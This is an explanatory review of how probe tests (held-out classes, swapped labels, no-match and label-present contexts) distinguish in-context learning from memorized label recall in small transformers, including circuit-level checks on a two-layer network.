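Both tests measure only what a network can do under favorable conditions. All five labels appeared in training, so the relabelling test uses new combinations of labels but no new labels. With only one drawing per character, the query was identical to one of the context images, so the network never had to recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting. And because the labels changed in every training sequence, the network had no memorized labels that could compete with the context.

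### When the image encoder is the problem

An image encoder turns each drawing into a vector before it reaches the transformer. Chan and colleagues used a ResNet, a common image-recognition network, and trained it together with the transformer, so it learned only from the training characters. If the encoder gives two unfamiliar characters nearly the same vector, even a perfect matching circuit can't tell them apart.

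A little arithmetic shows how this happens. An attention head typically gives each context item a weight proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's similarity to the query and β sets how sharply the head discriminates. With four items of each class, the share of attention that goes to the right class is

1 / (1 + e^(−βg)),

where g is the gap in similarity between the right class and the wrong one. Take β = 10. If the gap is 0.5, the right class gets over 99% of the attention. If a poor encoder shrinks the gap to 0.05, it gets 62%, and ordinary differences between drawings can easily tip the balance the wrong way. The held-out score would fall although the attention head was exactly the same.

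Testing on trained characters as well is a good check for this problem, since the encoder has learned to process them. Another option is to use an encoder that isn't trained during the experiment. In 2024 and 2025, Singh and colleagues used a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept it fixed so that it could not adapt to the training characters at the expense of the others.

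Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, showed that a network's matching mechanism can be largely separated from the way it encodes inputs. They trained a transformer to find a match among random vectors and copy the vector that came next. They then froze its internal layers and trained only new input and output layers for Omniglot. The network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that training from scratch required. The frozen layers must already have contained most of what the task needed, but a test with characters could hardly have revealed this without suitable input and output layers.

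The encoder can also influence which strategy a network learns. Chen and colleagues widened the output of their ResNet from 64 numbers to 512, then compressed it back to 64 so that the transformer stayed the same. ICL almost disappeared and recall became much stronger. If their test used trained characters, as it seems to have done, unfamiliar images cannot explain the loss of ICL. They speculate that the network tends to ignore the context when the query's own vector carries enough information to solve the task.

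### Tests with random vectors

Nguyen and Reddy avoided the encoder problem by using random vectors instead of images. Each item in their two-label task is a vector of 63 random numbers. For the ICL test, they drew new vectors, gave them random labels and built sequences in the usual way. The new vectors come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they are no harder to process.

Matching is also easier than with handwriting. The query is an exact copy of a context item, so their similarity, measured by the dot product, is about 1. The query's similarity to an unrelated item is typically within 0.13 of zero, and even the closest of the 99 other context items usually scores only about 0.3. A network that fails this test either has not learned to match or has something else interfering with its answer, such as stray output from the memory circuit.

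With vectors, the number of training items had an abrupt effect. Well below about 10,000 items, the networks memorized and never acquired ICL. Well above that number, they consistently acquired ICL and showed no recall. Close to the threshold, the state a run ended in depended on its random starting point. Averages near the threshold can therefore be misleading, since a mean ICL score of 0.75 could come from runs split evenly between 1 and 0.5.

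Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between memorization and the matching circuit. Early in training, the circuit grows at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of context items and c reflects the error that memorization hasn't yet removed. When there are few items to memorize, memorization quickly removes nearly all of the error, so c falls towards zero and the circuit stops growing before it becomes useful. When there are many, memorization takes longer and the circuit forms first. The same mechanism might explain why Chan and colleagues saw more ICL with more classes, but the threshold of 10,000 is specific to this task and shouldn't be assumed to hold for Omniglot.

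This design is a weaker test of new labels than the one with characters. It has only two labels, and during training each belonged to about half the items. The network has therefore copied both labels in every kind of context, and only the items in the test are new.

### The held-out test as the definition of "true" ICL

Researchers still commonly use success on unseen classes to distinguish real ICL from an imitation. Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) apply this criterion outside transformers in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*. They simulated networks of chemical reactions in which the input changes the reaction rates and the final concentrations give the answer. Their appendix describes a "novel class test of true ICL", in which the classes are new but the set of labels stays the same.

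When Floyd and colleagues trained networks on only 250 sequences, with few classes and little variation within each class, the networks did well on new sequences made from the training classes but badly on new classes. The researchers concluded that these networks had memorized their training classes and did not have true ICL, which a test on the training classes alone would not have shown.

But this failure differs from the one the image-label experiments test for. The chemical network has one output for each position in the context and answers by indicating which item matches the query, so it cannot output a stored label. When it fails on new classes, it has learned a way of comparing items that works only on familiar ones. A transformer that fails the held-out test might have the same problem, or it might have learned to recall labels without learning to compare items. Both count as in-weights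 learning in a broad sense, and the held-out score does not distinguish them.

Kapl and colleagues also measure ICL on held-out classes, but not every paper does. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, each of the 64 "rare" tokens in the ICL test appears thousands of times during training. The test therefore checks whether the network can use a new pairing of familiar items, but not whether matching would work on items absent from training.

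The choice of test classes may affect comparisons between papers. Chen and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer had more ICL and less recall than a 4-layer one. The results of Kapl and colleagues suggest the opposite. In their ICL test, a "grown" network clearly outperformed the ordinary 12-layer one, and a 4-layer network did about as well as the grown one. In 2023, Singh and colleagues had found no consistent effect of depth. The Chen and Singh results apparently come from trained characters and the Kapl results from held-out ones, but the experiments also differ in training data and training length. Running both versions of the probe on the same networks, as Chan and colleagues did in 2022, would show whether the choice of characters contributes to the disagreement.

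## Swapped labels that contradict what was memorized

With restricted scoring, the new-label probe excludes a trained character's memorized label from the comparison. The swapped-label probe includes that label in the context but pairs it with the wrong character. This shows which label the network gives when the context conflicts with what it memorized.

### Exchanging two labels

Singh and colleagues described the probe in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Training pairs X with 23 and Y with 24, and a test sequence such as this one exchanges the two labels:

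Y 23, Y 23, X 24, X 24, Y 23, X 24, X 24, Y 23, X ?

An answer of 24 means the network used the label in the context, and 23 means it used the label it had memorized. The score is the share of sequences on which the network gives the context's label. Singh and colleagues took the idea from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), which tested language models on prompts with flipped labels.

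Swapping the labels has an advantage over giving X an unrelated label, because both candidate answers then appear in the context four times each, and a tendency to copy labels from the context favours neither. If the context contained 24 but not 23, the same tendency would push the answer towards 24 even if the network had not matched the query to anything.

Training never includes such a conflict, because the label next to X is always 23. The loss therefore never trains the network to favor one source over the other when they disagree, and its answer on the probe is a side effect of how strong each strategy has become. Singh and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the second-layer attention heads in their two-layer networks of 2025 picked out the memorized label on swapped sequences much as they did on ordinary ones. This suggests that the unusual sequences did not make those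 networks behave abnormally.

### The effect of the number of classes

The 2023 experiment by Singh and colleagues was a short trial of the new probe. They had noticed that ICL faded sooner when the network received fixed vectors instead of learning its own image encoder. They therefore passed the Omniglot drawings through a frozen ResNet18, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained transformers on the resulting vectors. They used two datasets, one with 1,600 classes and one with 12,800, both with 20 exemplars per class.

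With 1,600 classes, the swapped-label score rose and then fell without passing 0.5. With 12,800 classes, it passed 0.5 and then decayed. The ordinary new-label probe showed no visible decay in the 12,800-class network over the same period, so someone using only that probe would have thought ICL was stable. Singh and colleagues concluded that the swapped-label probe can reveal transience earlier.

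They suggested that the 1,600-class network might have been overriding its memory on some sequences. That interpretation depends on the scoring method, which the appendix doesn't specify for this probe. Under restricted scoring, a score below 0.5 means that the network chose the memorized label more often than not. Under full scoring, the score would rise from about 0 to 0.5 if the network had only learned to guess between the two context labels, so guessing could account for part of the rise. The 12,800-class result is more reliable because guessing cannot raise the score above 0.5 under either method.

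In 2025, Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with two-layer networks and restricted scoring. Again, the score passed 0.5 only with a large number of classes. With 1,600 classes and 20 exemplars each, the score rose and fell by a smaller amount. With the same number of classes but only five exemplars each, ICL did not appear, and the network showed some pure recall late in training. They argue that when there is little to memorize, CIWL develops too quickly for ICL to take over.

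The score can recover after it falls. When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers and trained on 12,800 classes with five exemplars each, ICL faded and later came back. They limited their main analysis to networks without MLP layers because such reversals make it hard to predict a network's final behavior.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) also found that the number of classes matters in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. In their task, which had only two labels, each character's label occasionally flipped during training, and 5% of the labels in the context were wrong. For the test, they drew new labels for the context and checked whether the network's prediction was closer to the context label or to the current training label. With all 1,623 characters, predictions were closer to the context label throughout. With 100 characters, they were closer to the training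 label at first and to the context label later.

Memorization is easier with 100 characters than with 1,623 because each character is the query more often before its label changes. At the flip rate in this setup, a label lasted about 2,000 training steps on average. With 128 sequences per step, a given character was the query about 2,600 times before its label changed if there were 100 characters, and about 160 times if there were 1,623. Unlike in the Singh experiments, training included conflicts between context labels and memorized labels, because labels changed and some context labels were wrong. The network could learn from these conflicts which source was more reliable.

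### Other versions of the swap

Reddy used a swapped-label test as a secondary measure of ICL, alongside a test on new classes. The context gives a trained class a different label from the one it had in training, and the network is correct if it outputs the new label. The paper doesn't specify how the new label is chosen, so it's unclear whether two classes in the context exchange labels.

How the labels are swapped affects the score of a network that uses CIWL. If two classes exchange labels, the stored label is still in the context, so the network picks it and scores 0. If a new label replaces the stored one, the network has to choose among context labels that its weights don't associate with the query, and it is sometimes right by chance.

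The chance level also differs from that in the Singh experiments. Reddy plotted results for contexts of eight items, two from each of four classes, with 32 possible labels. A network that guesses among the context labels would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.5 would show some use of the pairings. Reddy did not observe transience in these networks and suggested that larger ones might lose ICL because they slowly memorize the training data.

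Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, ran both of Reddy's tests on transformers and two kinds of network built from MLPs. For every model and setting, accuracy on new classes was virtually identical to accuracy on swapped labels. This looks inconsistent with the 2023 results, in which the swapped-label score fell while the new-label score held steady, possibly because Tong and Pehlevan compared trained networks across increasing numbers of classes, and most of those networks may have relied on only one strategy. A network with only one strategy gets similar scores on both tests, passing both if it matches and failing both if it recalls. The scores differ when a network can do both and its memory is the stronger of the two.

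Combining the two scores is therefore risky. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on Reddy's task and on a version with two types of input. Their swapped-label test randomly permutes the labels in the context, and they report ICL accuracy as the average of the scores on this test and on a test with new classes. A network that labels new classes perfectly but always gives the memorized label when the context contradicts it would average 0.5, the same as a network that scores 0.5 on both tests.

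Huang and colleagues found that adding layers or attention heads lowered ICL accuracy and raised recall when the training data stayed the same. They interpret this as a shift towards memorization and say that larger networks can still learn ICL if the data are varied enough. The averaged score is consistent with that, but it can't show whether the larger networks became worse at matching or matched equally well but memory overrode the result. Separate curves for the two tests would distinguish these explanations.

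Another drawback of random permutations is that they sometimes leave a label unchanged. If the context contains m different labels and every permutation is equally likely, the query's class keeps its original label in 1/m of cases. A network that relied entirely on memory would then score 1/8 with eight labels and 1/2 with two, instead of 0. Researchers can avoid this by discarding permutations that leave the query's label unchanged.

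### What a score of 0 leaves open

Singh and colleagues interpreted a score of 0 as IWL in 2023 and as CIWL in 2025. This probe cannot distinguish the two strategies, because both return the stored label. They changed their interpretation because of other probes, on which the 2025 networks did well only when the correct label was present in the context.

Replacing the stored label with an unrelated one and using full scoring would separate the two, because only pure recall would still give 23. But this is a new-label probe on trained classes, so a tendency to copy context labels would again work against the memorized answer.

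As the earlier example with two added circuits showed, a network with a low swapped-label score may still be able to match. The 12,800-class network of 2023 was somewhat similar, in that its swapped-label score fell while its new-label score stayed steady.

Flat accuracy on new labels doesn't prove that the model's matching circuit was intact, since a circuit can weaken considerably before accuracy changes. The probability the model assigned to the correct new label would help settle this. It should have fallen if the circuit was weakening, and held steady if memory had simply become stronger than the circuit.

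### What a score near one half can mean

At least three kinds of network score about 0.5 under restricted scoring with two labels. One guesses between the context labels. Another is influenced almost equally by context and memory on every sequence, so small differences between drawings decide the answer. A third follows memory for some classes and context for others.

The additive model illustrates the differences. In this example, the context circuit pushes towards the context label with a strength of 3, and memory pushes towards the stored label with a strength that may vary by class. The table's probabilities compare only the two labels in the context.

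| Network | Swapped-label score for each class | Probability of the context label, swapped sequence | Probability of the right label, training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between the two labels | About 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory strength 3 for every class | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Memory strength 0 for half the classes, 6 for the rest | 1 or 0 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.95 or 0.9999 |

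Scoring each class separately identifies the divided network, because half its classes score 1 and the other half score 0. This requires more test sequences than a single average does. With 25 sequences per class, a class with a true score of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1, small enough to distinguish it from a class at 0 or 1. Testing 12,800 classes this way takes 320,000 sequences.

Even per-class scores can hide differences between drawings of the same character. A network may have memorized ten of a character's 20 drawings well and the other ten poorly. The class would then score 0.5, although the answer for each drawing is predictable. Researchers could check for this by grouping the results by drawing.

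Output probabilities offer an easier check. On swapped sequences, the divided network's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, while those of the balanced and guessing networks stay around 0.5. Ordinary training sequences can then distinguish the balanced network from the guessing one. Context and memory support the same label in these sequences, so the balanced network gives that label a probability near 1, while the guessing network remains at 0.5.

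Ku and colleagues turned the network's losses into a single preference score:

S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

E_ICL is the loss measured against the context label, and E_IWL is the loss measured against the label from training. A score near 1 means the network relies on the context, a score near 0 means it relies on memory, and 0.5 marks the crossover. Unlike a count of answers, the score reflects how confident the network is. But if researchers average the losses over many conflicting prompts before taking the ratio, all three networks in the table still score 0.5. The average losses themselves do distinguish the divided network from the other two. Against either label, the average loss is about 0.69 for the guessing and balanced networks and about 1.55 for the divided one, which is confidently wrong half the time whichever label is used.

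A network that Reddy trained on Zipf-distributed classes divided them in this way, memorizing the most common classes but not the less frequent ones. The swapped-label score would then depend on how the experimenters sample the test queries. A hypothetical network might recall the ten most common of 12,800 classes and use the context for all the others. With a Zipf exponent of 1, those ten classes make up about 29% of draws, so the network would score about 0.71 if queries followed the training frequencies. It would score above 0.99 if every class were equally likely to be the query.

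In the main 2025 experiment, the classes were equally common and the score fell from near 1 to 0. Guessing can't explain the scores around 0.5 during the fall, because the network was above chance on both the new-label and label-present probes at the time. Singh and colleagues describe the two strategies as roughly balanced at that point. The average doesn't show whether they were balanced within each sequence or whether some classes had already switched to memory. Some classes probably switched earlier than others, since some characters are easier to memorize.

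### Measuring which strategy dominates

Singh and colleagues defend the probe as a measure of which strategy dominates when both are present. The other probes cannot measure this because each prevents one strategy from producing the right answer. Memorized labels are no help on the new-label probe, and on the label-present probe the context contains no match for the matching circuit to use. A network with a strong matching circuit and an even stronger memory could score well on both, and the scores would not show which strategy determines its answer when the two disagree.

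For much of its training, between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, the 2025 network showed both ICL and CIWL. The swapped-label score peaked early in this period, when ICL determined most answers, and then fell as CIWL took over. The other two curves show ICL declining and CIWL growing, but only the swapped-label curve shows when CIWL began to determine most answers. The score does not always fall. It stayed at 1 in a run where the context contained the exact drawing used as the query.

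Swapped labels test whether context or memory has more influence when the two conflict, which doesn't fully show how the network solves its training task. On a training sequence, both support the same answer and may contribute to the network's confidence. A network can score 0 on swapped labels even if memory is only slightly stronger than the context circuit, so the circuit may still provide nearly half of the support for the correct label during training.

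Kapl and colleagues did not include a conflict test in their 2026 comparison of transformer architectures. In their experiment with fixed labels, accuracy on held-out characters rose early and then gradually declined as recall improved. The weights hold no label for a held-out character, so a stored label for that character cannot have caused the decline. The curves show that the networks' ability to handle unfamiliar characters changed, but finding out when memory began to override the context for familiar ones would require a swapped-label test.

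## Queries with no matching example, with and without the right label in context

A score of 0 on the swapped-label probe is consistent with both IWL and CIWL, because the label stored in the weights also appears in the context. To distinguish them, researchers use contexts with no examples of the query's class. The no-match probe also omits the class's label, while the label-present probe keeps the label but attaches it to an image of another class.

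### Why the no-match probe became the measure of IWL

Chan and colleagues (2022) built each no-match sequence by drawing nine different classes at random from the training set, eight for the context and one for the query. Every class kept its training label. The context therefore held no evidence about the query's label, so they reasoned that a correct answer had to come from the weights.

A high score on this probe is good evidence of recall, but a low score is harder to interpret. The network may not have stored the label, or it may have stored it but favour labels that appear in the context. A context without a match may also disrupt the network's processing so much that the stored label has no effect on the answer.

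The earlier scoring formula shows how a preference for context labels can hide a memory stored in the weights. Suppose the weights give label 23 a strength of 4 for character X and every other label a strength of 0, and each label in the context gets a bonus b. The context pairs A with label 7 and B with label 310. With b = 3, the network correctly answers 23. With b = 6, labels 7 and 310 both outrank 23, so the network gets the query wrong and its score falls from 1 to 0, even though its memory of X is the same.

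### How the training data make the probe familiar or strange

Most of the 2022 networks trained partly on non-bursty sequences. With 1,600 classes, the nine images in such a sequence all belong to different classes about 98% of the time, so nearly all non-bursty sequences have the same form as the no-match probe. If 10% of the data are non-bursty, a run of 500,000 steps with 32 sequences per step includes 1.6 million non-bursty sequences, or 1,000 for each query class.

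When a network is trained only on bursty sequences, every training query has a matching example in context that gives the answer. Singh and colleagues pointed out this difference from mixed training in 2023, in a caption to the older curves. They said that networks with mixed training had high no-match scores because the probe resembled some of their training data. Their own all-bursty networks got 100% of training sequences right, but no-match accuracy rose very slowly, which they attributed to the unfamiliar form of the test.

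Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. Non-bursty sequences also train recall directly, because a network that only picks among context labels gets them wrong. If such a network gave the correct, absent label a probability of 1/1,600, its loss on each of these sequences would be about 7.4. With 10% non-bursty data, that would add 0.74 to its average loss, which would push training strongly toward storing labels in a form that works without the context. The higher scores after mixed training therefore don't show that the all-bursty networks had stored the labels equally well and merely failed to retrieve them.

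Lack of capacity doesn't explain the low scores either, since a transformer of this kind can learn the labels in a usable form if training requires it. Singh and colleagues trained separate networks only on no-match sequences, and these learned to recall labels, with wider networks doing better.

In the main synthetic task used by Bryan Chan and colleagues, the context holds a single labelled example. They trained one reference network only on contexts that matched the query and another only on contexts that didn't. The first can get every training sequence right by copying the one label it sees, without comparing the images, and it fails when the context is irrelevant. This failure is little evidence of how much the network could have memorized, because its training never required it to memorize anything.

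Their main network trained on 10% irrelevant contexts, so novelty could not explain a low score on them. Their definition of pure IWL is also stricter than a single no-match score, because it requires low error whether or not the context is relevant. A network that uses CIWL would not meet this definition, because it needs the right label in context.

### Putting the right label back

In bursty training data, the right label always appears in the context. Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023 that this might encourage networks to copy labels from the context without checking which images they belonged to. To allow for such copying, they built the label-present probe, which they called "IWL-copy-available", by replacing one randomly chosen label in a no-match sequence with the correct one.

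In their example, training had paired A with 0, B with 1 and X with 23. The no-match sequence, slightly shortened, was

A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, X ?

and the label-present version was

A 0, C 2, F 5, B 23, Y 24, D 3, H 7, X ?

The second context still contains no X, and its only example with the label 23 is a B, which is misleading. A network that relied on the context's pairings would have no basis for predicting 23 for X.

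Singh and colleagues ran both probes in the short trial that used a frozen image encoder and introduced the swapped-label probe. The networks scored better on the label-present probe than on the no-match probe, and started improving on it earlier in training. The researchers concluded that copying affected the networks' answers, and suggested in their discussion that a network might use the context to narrow down the possible outputs and its weights to choose among them.

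A network that picks one of the eight context labels at random is right 12.5% of the time on the label-present probe and never on the no-match probe. A higher score on the label-present probe therefore shows that the weights help to select the label only if it exceeds 12.5%. The early rise in that score is ambiguous for the same reason, because networks often learn to output context labels before they learn anything about individual classes.

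### The 2025 experiment

Two years later, Singh and colleagues made the label-present probe one of their main measurements. They wanted a network small enough to analyze in detail, so they used two attention layers with eight heads each and vectors of 64 numbers, and left out the usual MLP layers. They trained the network on 12,800 Omniglot classes with 20 drawings each, using only bursty sequences, 32 per step.

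The position of each item in the sequence mattered, and the network received it through vectors learned during training. When the researchers tried two standard fixed schemes instead, ICL did not appear in the two-layer network, although larger networks don't need learned position vectors.

With only two context pairs, the sequences for the different tests are very similar:

| Sequence | First pair | Second pair | Query |
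|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23 | B 310 | X ? |
| Label-present | A 23 | B 310 | X ? |
| No-match | A 7 | B 310 | X ? |

Changing one image in the training sequence gives the label-present sequence, and changing one label in the label-present sequence gives the no-match sequence. If a network succeeds on the label-present probe but fails on the no-match probe, the presence of the label 23 must explain the difference. An unfamiliar pairing can't explain the failure, because only the label-present sequence contains one (A 23), while both images in the no-match sequence have their usual labels.

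The researchers added the new-label and swapped-label probes and tracked all four scores through training. For every probe except no-match, they compared only the two context labels, so chance was 0.5.

| Stage of training | New-label | Swapped-label | Label-present | No-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0 |
| ICL determines most answers | Above 0.5 | Near 1 | Above 0.5 | About 0 |
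| ICL and CIWL are balanced | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0 |
| End | About 0.5 | 0 | 0.987 | 0.0008 |

The new-label and swapped-label scores were flat at first, then rose as the network began to match images and copy their labels. The network showed both ICL and CIWL from about 3 million sequences, when each drawing had been the query about 12 times on average, to about 20 million, when each had been the query about 78 times. The no-match score stayed close to chance throughout.

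Changing the order of the training data made almost no difference to the pattern, and starting from different random weights changed the timing but not the general shape of the curves.

While the in-context and in-weights solutions coexist, the label-present curve reflects both how much the network has memorized and interference from the matching circuit. With no match to find, that circuit pushes towards the wrong label half the time, and stored associations have to overcome this. Some of the later rise in the score may therefore come from the matching circuit fading rather than from better memory.

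As ICL took hold, the loss on the label-present probe briefly rose before falling again. Singh and colleagues speculate that competition from ICL set back the development of CIWL. But the loss would also rise if the stored associations stayed the same and a newly formed matching circuit began to push the output towards the wrong label on half the sequences. The loss depends only on the combined output, so it can't separate the two explanations.

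A one-layer version of the network provides a check on the probes. The usual match-and-copy circuit needs two layers, so a one-layer network should be unable to use ICL, and the new-label probe showed none. The network still learned CIWL as well as the two-layer one did, so the label-present probe can detect this strategy in a network that has never used ICL.

### Why the final pair of scores points to CIWL

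At the end of training, the two-layer network scored 98.7% on the label-present probe and 0.08% on the no-match probe. Of the four decision rules described earlier, only CIWL predicts near-perfect accuracy with the label in the context and almost complete failure without it.

These two figures alone leave a gap in the argument because they are scored differently. The 98.7% comes from comparing two labels, whereas the 0.08% comes from comparing all 12,800. A network could ignore the context and have only a vague memory, so that it usually ranks the right label high but rarely first. If about 160 of the 12,800 labels outranked the right one on average, the network would still prefer the right label to a random alternative 98.7% of the time. It could easily score close to zero on the no-match probe, and its two scores would then look like CIWL even though the context had no influence on its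 answers.

If both probes were scored over all labels, the network with the vague memory would fail the label-present probe too, because putting 23 in the context would not move it to the top of the ranking. Singh and colleagues ran the experiment 16 times longer and plotted both scores over all 12,800 labels. The label-present score still levelled off at a high value, while the no-match score stayed close to zero. Putting the label in the context therefore does raise it above thousands of others.

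Whether the 0.08% is more than noise depends on the size of the test. In 10,000 sequences, it would mean eight right answers where chance (0.008%) predicts about one, which would be hard to dismiss as luck. In a much smaller test, a single lucky answer could produce the same percentage.

### How earlier experiments recorded the same behaviour

The new-label and no-match probes were the usual pair before 2025. On these probes, a network that uses CIWL appears to have lost ICL and gained hardly any IWL. Only its high training accuracy shows that something else must be producing the answers.

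In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that as ICL faded, the no-match score was low but rising, even though training accuracy was perfect. They described ICL as slowly giving way to IWL. If the score was low only because the test was unfamiliar, there was no need to look for another strategy. In slides for their 2025 conference talk, Singh and colleagues asked why the no-match score stayed around zero, noted that earlier work had found the same thing, and gave CIWL as the answer.

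That answer is plausible for the large 2023 networks, but the evidence is indirect because the label-present results came from shorter runs with a frozen image encoder. The main runs used 12 layers and an encoder that was trained with the transformer. The main networks' no-match scores also rose noticeably over long training. These networks may well have used CIWL for most of their answers while also developing some pure recall.

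The same may be true of the networks that Kapl and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, because they measured IWL only with the no-match probe. The looped network's lower score could mean that it memorized fewer labels, or that it memorized as many in a form that depends on the context.

A 2023 finding about regularization has a similar limitation. Singh and colleagues found that ICL persisted under a suitable penalty on large weights, and they reported little or no IWL in these networks. The no-match probe supports the claim about IWL only for pure recall, because a network that combined lasting ICL with a fair amount of CIWL would have produced the same two curves.

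The 2025 network may have developed unusually little pure recall because it has only attention layers, and earlier research had linked stored facts to MLP layers. When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers, the curves for 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each looked much the same, but with few classes and few drawings the no-match score rose far more than it had without MLPs. The almost total dependence on context labels therefore may not hold for every transformer.

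### Is the memory absent or suppressed?

The two probes show that the 2025 network gives the stored label only when that label is in the context, but they don't show why it fails otherwise. The weights may only let the network recognize the right label among those in the context, not produce it from the query alone. Or the network may be able to produce the label from the query, but an unfamiliar context suppresses this ability. The second explanation also predicts success on the label-present sequence and failure on the no-match probe, because the context always contained the answer in training and only the label-present sequence preserves this.

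Nguyen and Reddy provide some evidence that unfamiliar contexts don't always suppress recall. Contexts without a copy of the query were new to their networks, yet networks with few items to memorize still scored high on them. But removing the copy changed only one of 100 context items, whereas a no-match sequence in the 2025 experiment replaces half the context. The right label was also almost always in the context, so a network that needed it there would still have scored high.

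Chen and colleagues recorded their networks' internal representations of the query when its class was missing from the context, and measured whether drawings of the same character formed distinct clusters. Networks with tighter clusters had higher no-match scores, so weak recall went with poor separation of the characters near the output rather than with clear recognition that failed to produce a label. However, these networks had trained partly on non-bursty data, so they had already seen contexts without the query's class. In an all-bursty network, tight clusters and a no-match score near zero would suggest that the network recognizes the character but can't produce the label on its own.

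When Singh and colleagues switched off all the attention heads in the 2025 network, which left it no access to the context, it still ranked the right label above a random one 62% of the time. This result is the most direct clue for that network, and it shows a weak memory independent of the context. The low no-match score is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong memory outside the attention heads, though the result doesn't rule out one that depends on attention to the query itself.

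A change in scoring could test for suppression without examining the network's internals. Every context label is wrong on a no-match sequence, so researchers could exclude those labels and take the highest-ranked remaining label as the network's answer. In the earlier example with b = 6, this would exclude labels 7 and 310, and the answer would be 23. A large increase in the score would show that the context labels had been suppressing correct answers stored in the weights. A score that stayed near zero would be inconclusive, because the unfamiliar context might also have disrupted recall before it reached the output.

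A short period of extra training could help with that case. Researchers could briefly train an all-bursty network on no-match sequences with queries from half of the classes, then run the no-match probe on the other half. The network would get used to answering without a match but would get no practice at recalling the labels of the other half. If scores on that half jumped too, the network had probably already stored those labels in a form that it could quickly learn to use. If only the practised classes improved, the original training had probably left the network able to recognize a label in the context but not to produce it unaided.

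## Checking the probes against circuits inside the network

Researchers use probes to infer a network's strategy from its answers, but different mechanisms can produce the same answers. They can test the inference by altering part of the network and checking whether its answers change as expected if it uses that strategy. Singh and colleagues did this in 2025 with the two-layer network whose probe scores suggested CIWL.

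At the query's position, an attention head computes a search vector and compares it with a key at each earlier position. (The search vector is usually called a "query" too, but here "query" always means the last image.) The better the match, the more attention that position gets. The head then outputs the sum of the values at those positions, weighted by attention. In the second layer, the search vectors, keys and values can all depend on what the first layer added.

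### Attending to a label and copying it

The simplest method is to record how much each head attends to each position. At the end of training, all eight second-layer heads attended mainly to the label that training had paired with the query. On the label-present sequence A 23, B 310, X ?, where 23 was X's label in training, they attended to 23 although it followed an A. They did the same when 23 was in the second pair.

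Attention patterns alone don't show that a head affects the answer, because it might attend to a label and pass on nothing useful. Singh and colleagues therefore clamped the attention, setting it by hand. They switched off all the second-layer heads except one, then gave a chosen share of its attention to the right label and the rest to the wrong one. Across 5,000 label-present sequences, accuracy rose with the share given to the right label for each of the eight heads. The heads therefore copy the labels they attend to, which is direct evidence that the network takes its answer from the context.

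Another common method is ablation, which removes a component's output to see what the network can no longer do. It can mislead when several components do the same job, because removing them one at a time can make each one look unimportant. In their 2024 study of induction heads, Singh and colleagues found that removing any one second-layer head barely lowered accuracy, with a drop of only about one percentage point for the strongest head. Yet that head could reach 98% accuracy on its own, and so could the other seven together.

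The heads' effects roughly added together in the 2024 network but interacted in a more complicated way in the 2025 network. There, sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the whole network perform worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the eight small heads store 12,800 associations in overlapping form, though they call their evidence preliminary.

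### What the first layer contributes

A one-layer network can learn CIWL, so the first layer of the two-layer network might have contributed nothing. To find out, the researchers ran the network intact and saved the second layer's attention patterns, keys, values and queries. They then switched off the first layer's heads and restored everything they had saved except the part they wanted to test. If they left out the keys, for example, any loss of accuracy had to come from the first layer's effect on the keys.

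The table shows results for the label-present probe, where chance is 50%. The last two rows cover a different route, directly from the query image to the output without passing through any attention head.

| What the researchers removed | Label-present accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| First layer's direct effect on the output | 98.5% |
| First layer's effect on second-layer search vectors | 95.4% |
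| First layer's effect on second-layer values | 59.3% |
| First layer's effect on second-layer keys | 57.5% |
| Direct route from query image to output | 96.7% |
| All attention heads, leaving only the direct route | 62.5% |

The first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the answer, but the second layer can barely choose the right label without the keys and values that the first layer helps build. ICL depends on the first layer in a similar way, because the first layer copies each image to the position of its label and the second layer uses that copy as a key.

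Singh and colleagues believe that in CIWL the first layer instead turns each label into something like a typical image of its class. The second layer could then do the same thing in both strategies, which is to find the key that resembles the query and copy the label at that position. They could not verify this directly, but the idea accounts for the answers on every probe:

| Sequence | Keys if the first layer copies the preceding image | Answer | Keys if the first layer looks up the label's class | Answer |
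|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: X 23, B 310, X ? | X, B | 23 | X, B | 23 |
| Swapped-label: X 24, Y 23, X ? | X, Y | 24 | Y, X | 23 |
| New-label: X 0, Y 1, X ? | X, Y | 0 | The classes trained with 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Label-present: A 23, B 310, X ? | A, B | 23 or 310 | X, B | 23 |
| No-match: A 7, B 310, X ? | A, B | 7 or 310 | A, B | 7 or 310 |

### Combining layers from different points in training

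If both strategies use the same second layer, the change from ICL to CIWL should happen in the first layer. Attention patterns support this. While the network relied on ICL, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it. Later, the heads attended from each label to itself.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea by combining parts of two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each hybrid network had its first layer from an earlier checkpoint and its second layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch of training, the hybrids reproduced the rise and fall of all the probe scores plotted for the original network. A second layer from a network that used CIWL could therefore still perform ICL when it received output from an earlier first layer.

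They also did the reverse, holding the first layer at one checkpoint and taking the second layer from later ones, and the scores stayed almost flat. Together, these results are strong evidence that the first layer drives the switch. The second layer's weights may have kept changing, but any changes had little effect on the probe scores.

Ablation also supports the usual interpretation of the new-label probe, that its score depends on matching images in the context. The researchers identified three first-layer heads that attended to the previous image. When they removed these heads from checkpoints around the peak of ICL, the new-label score fell to chance.

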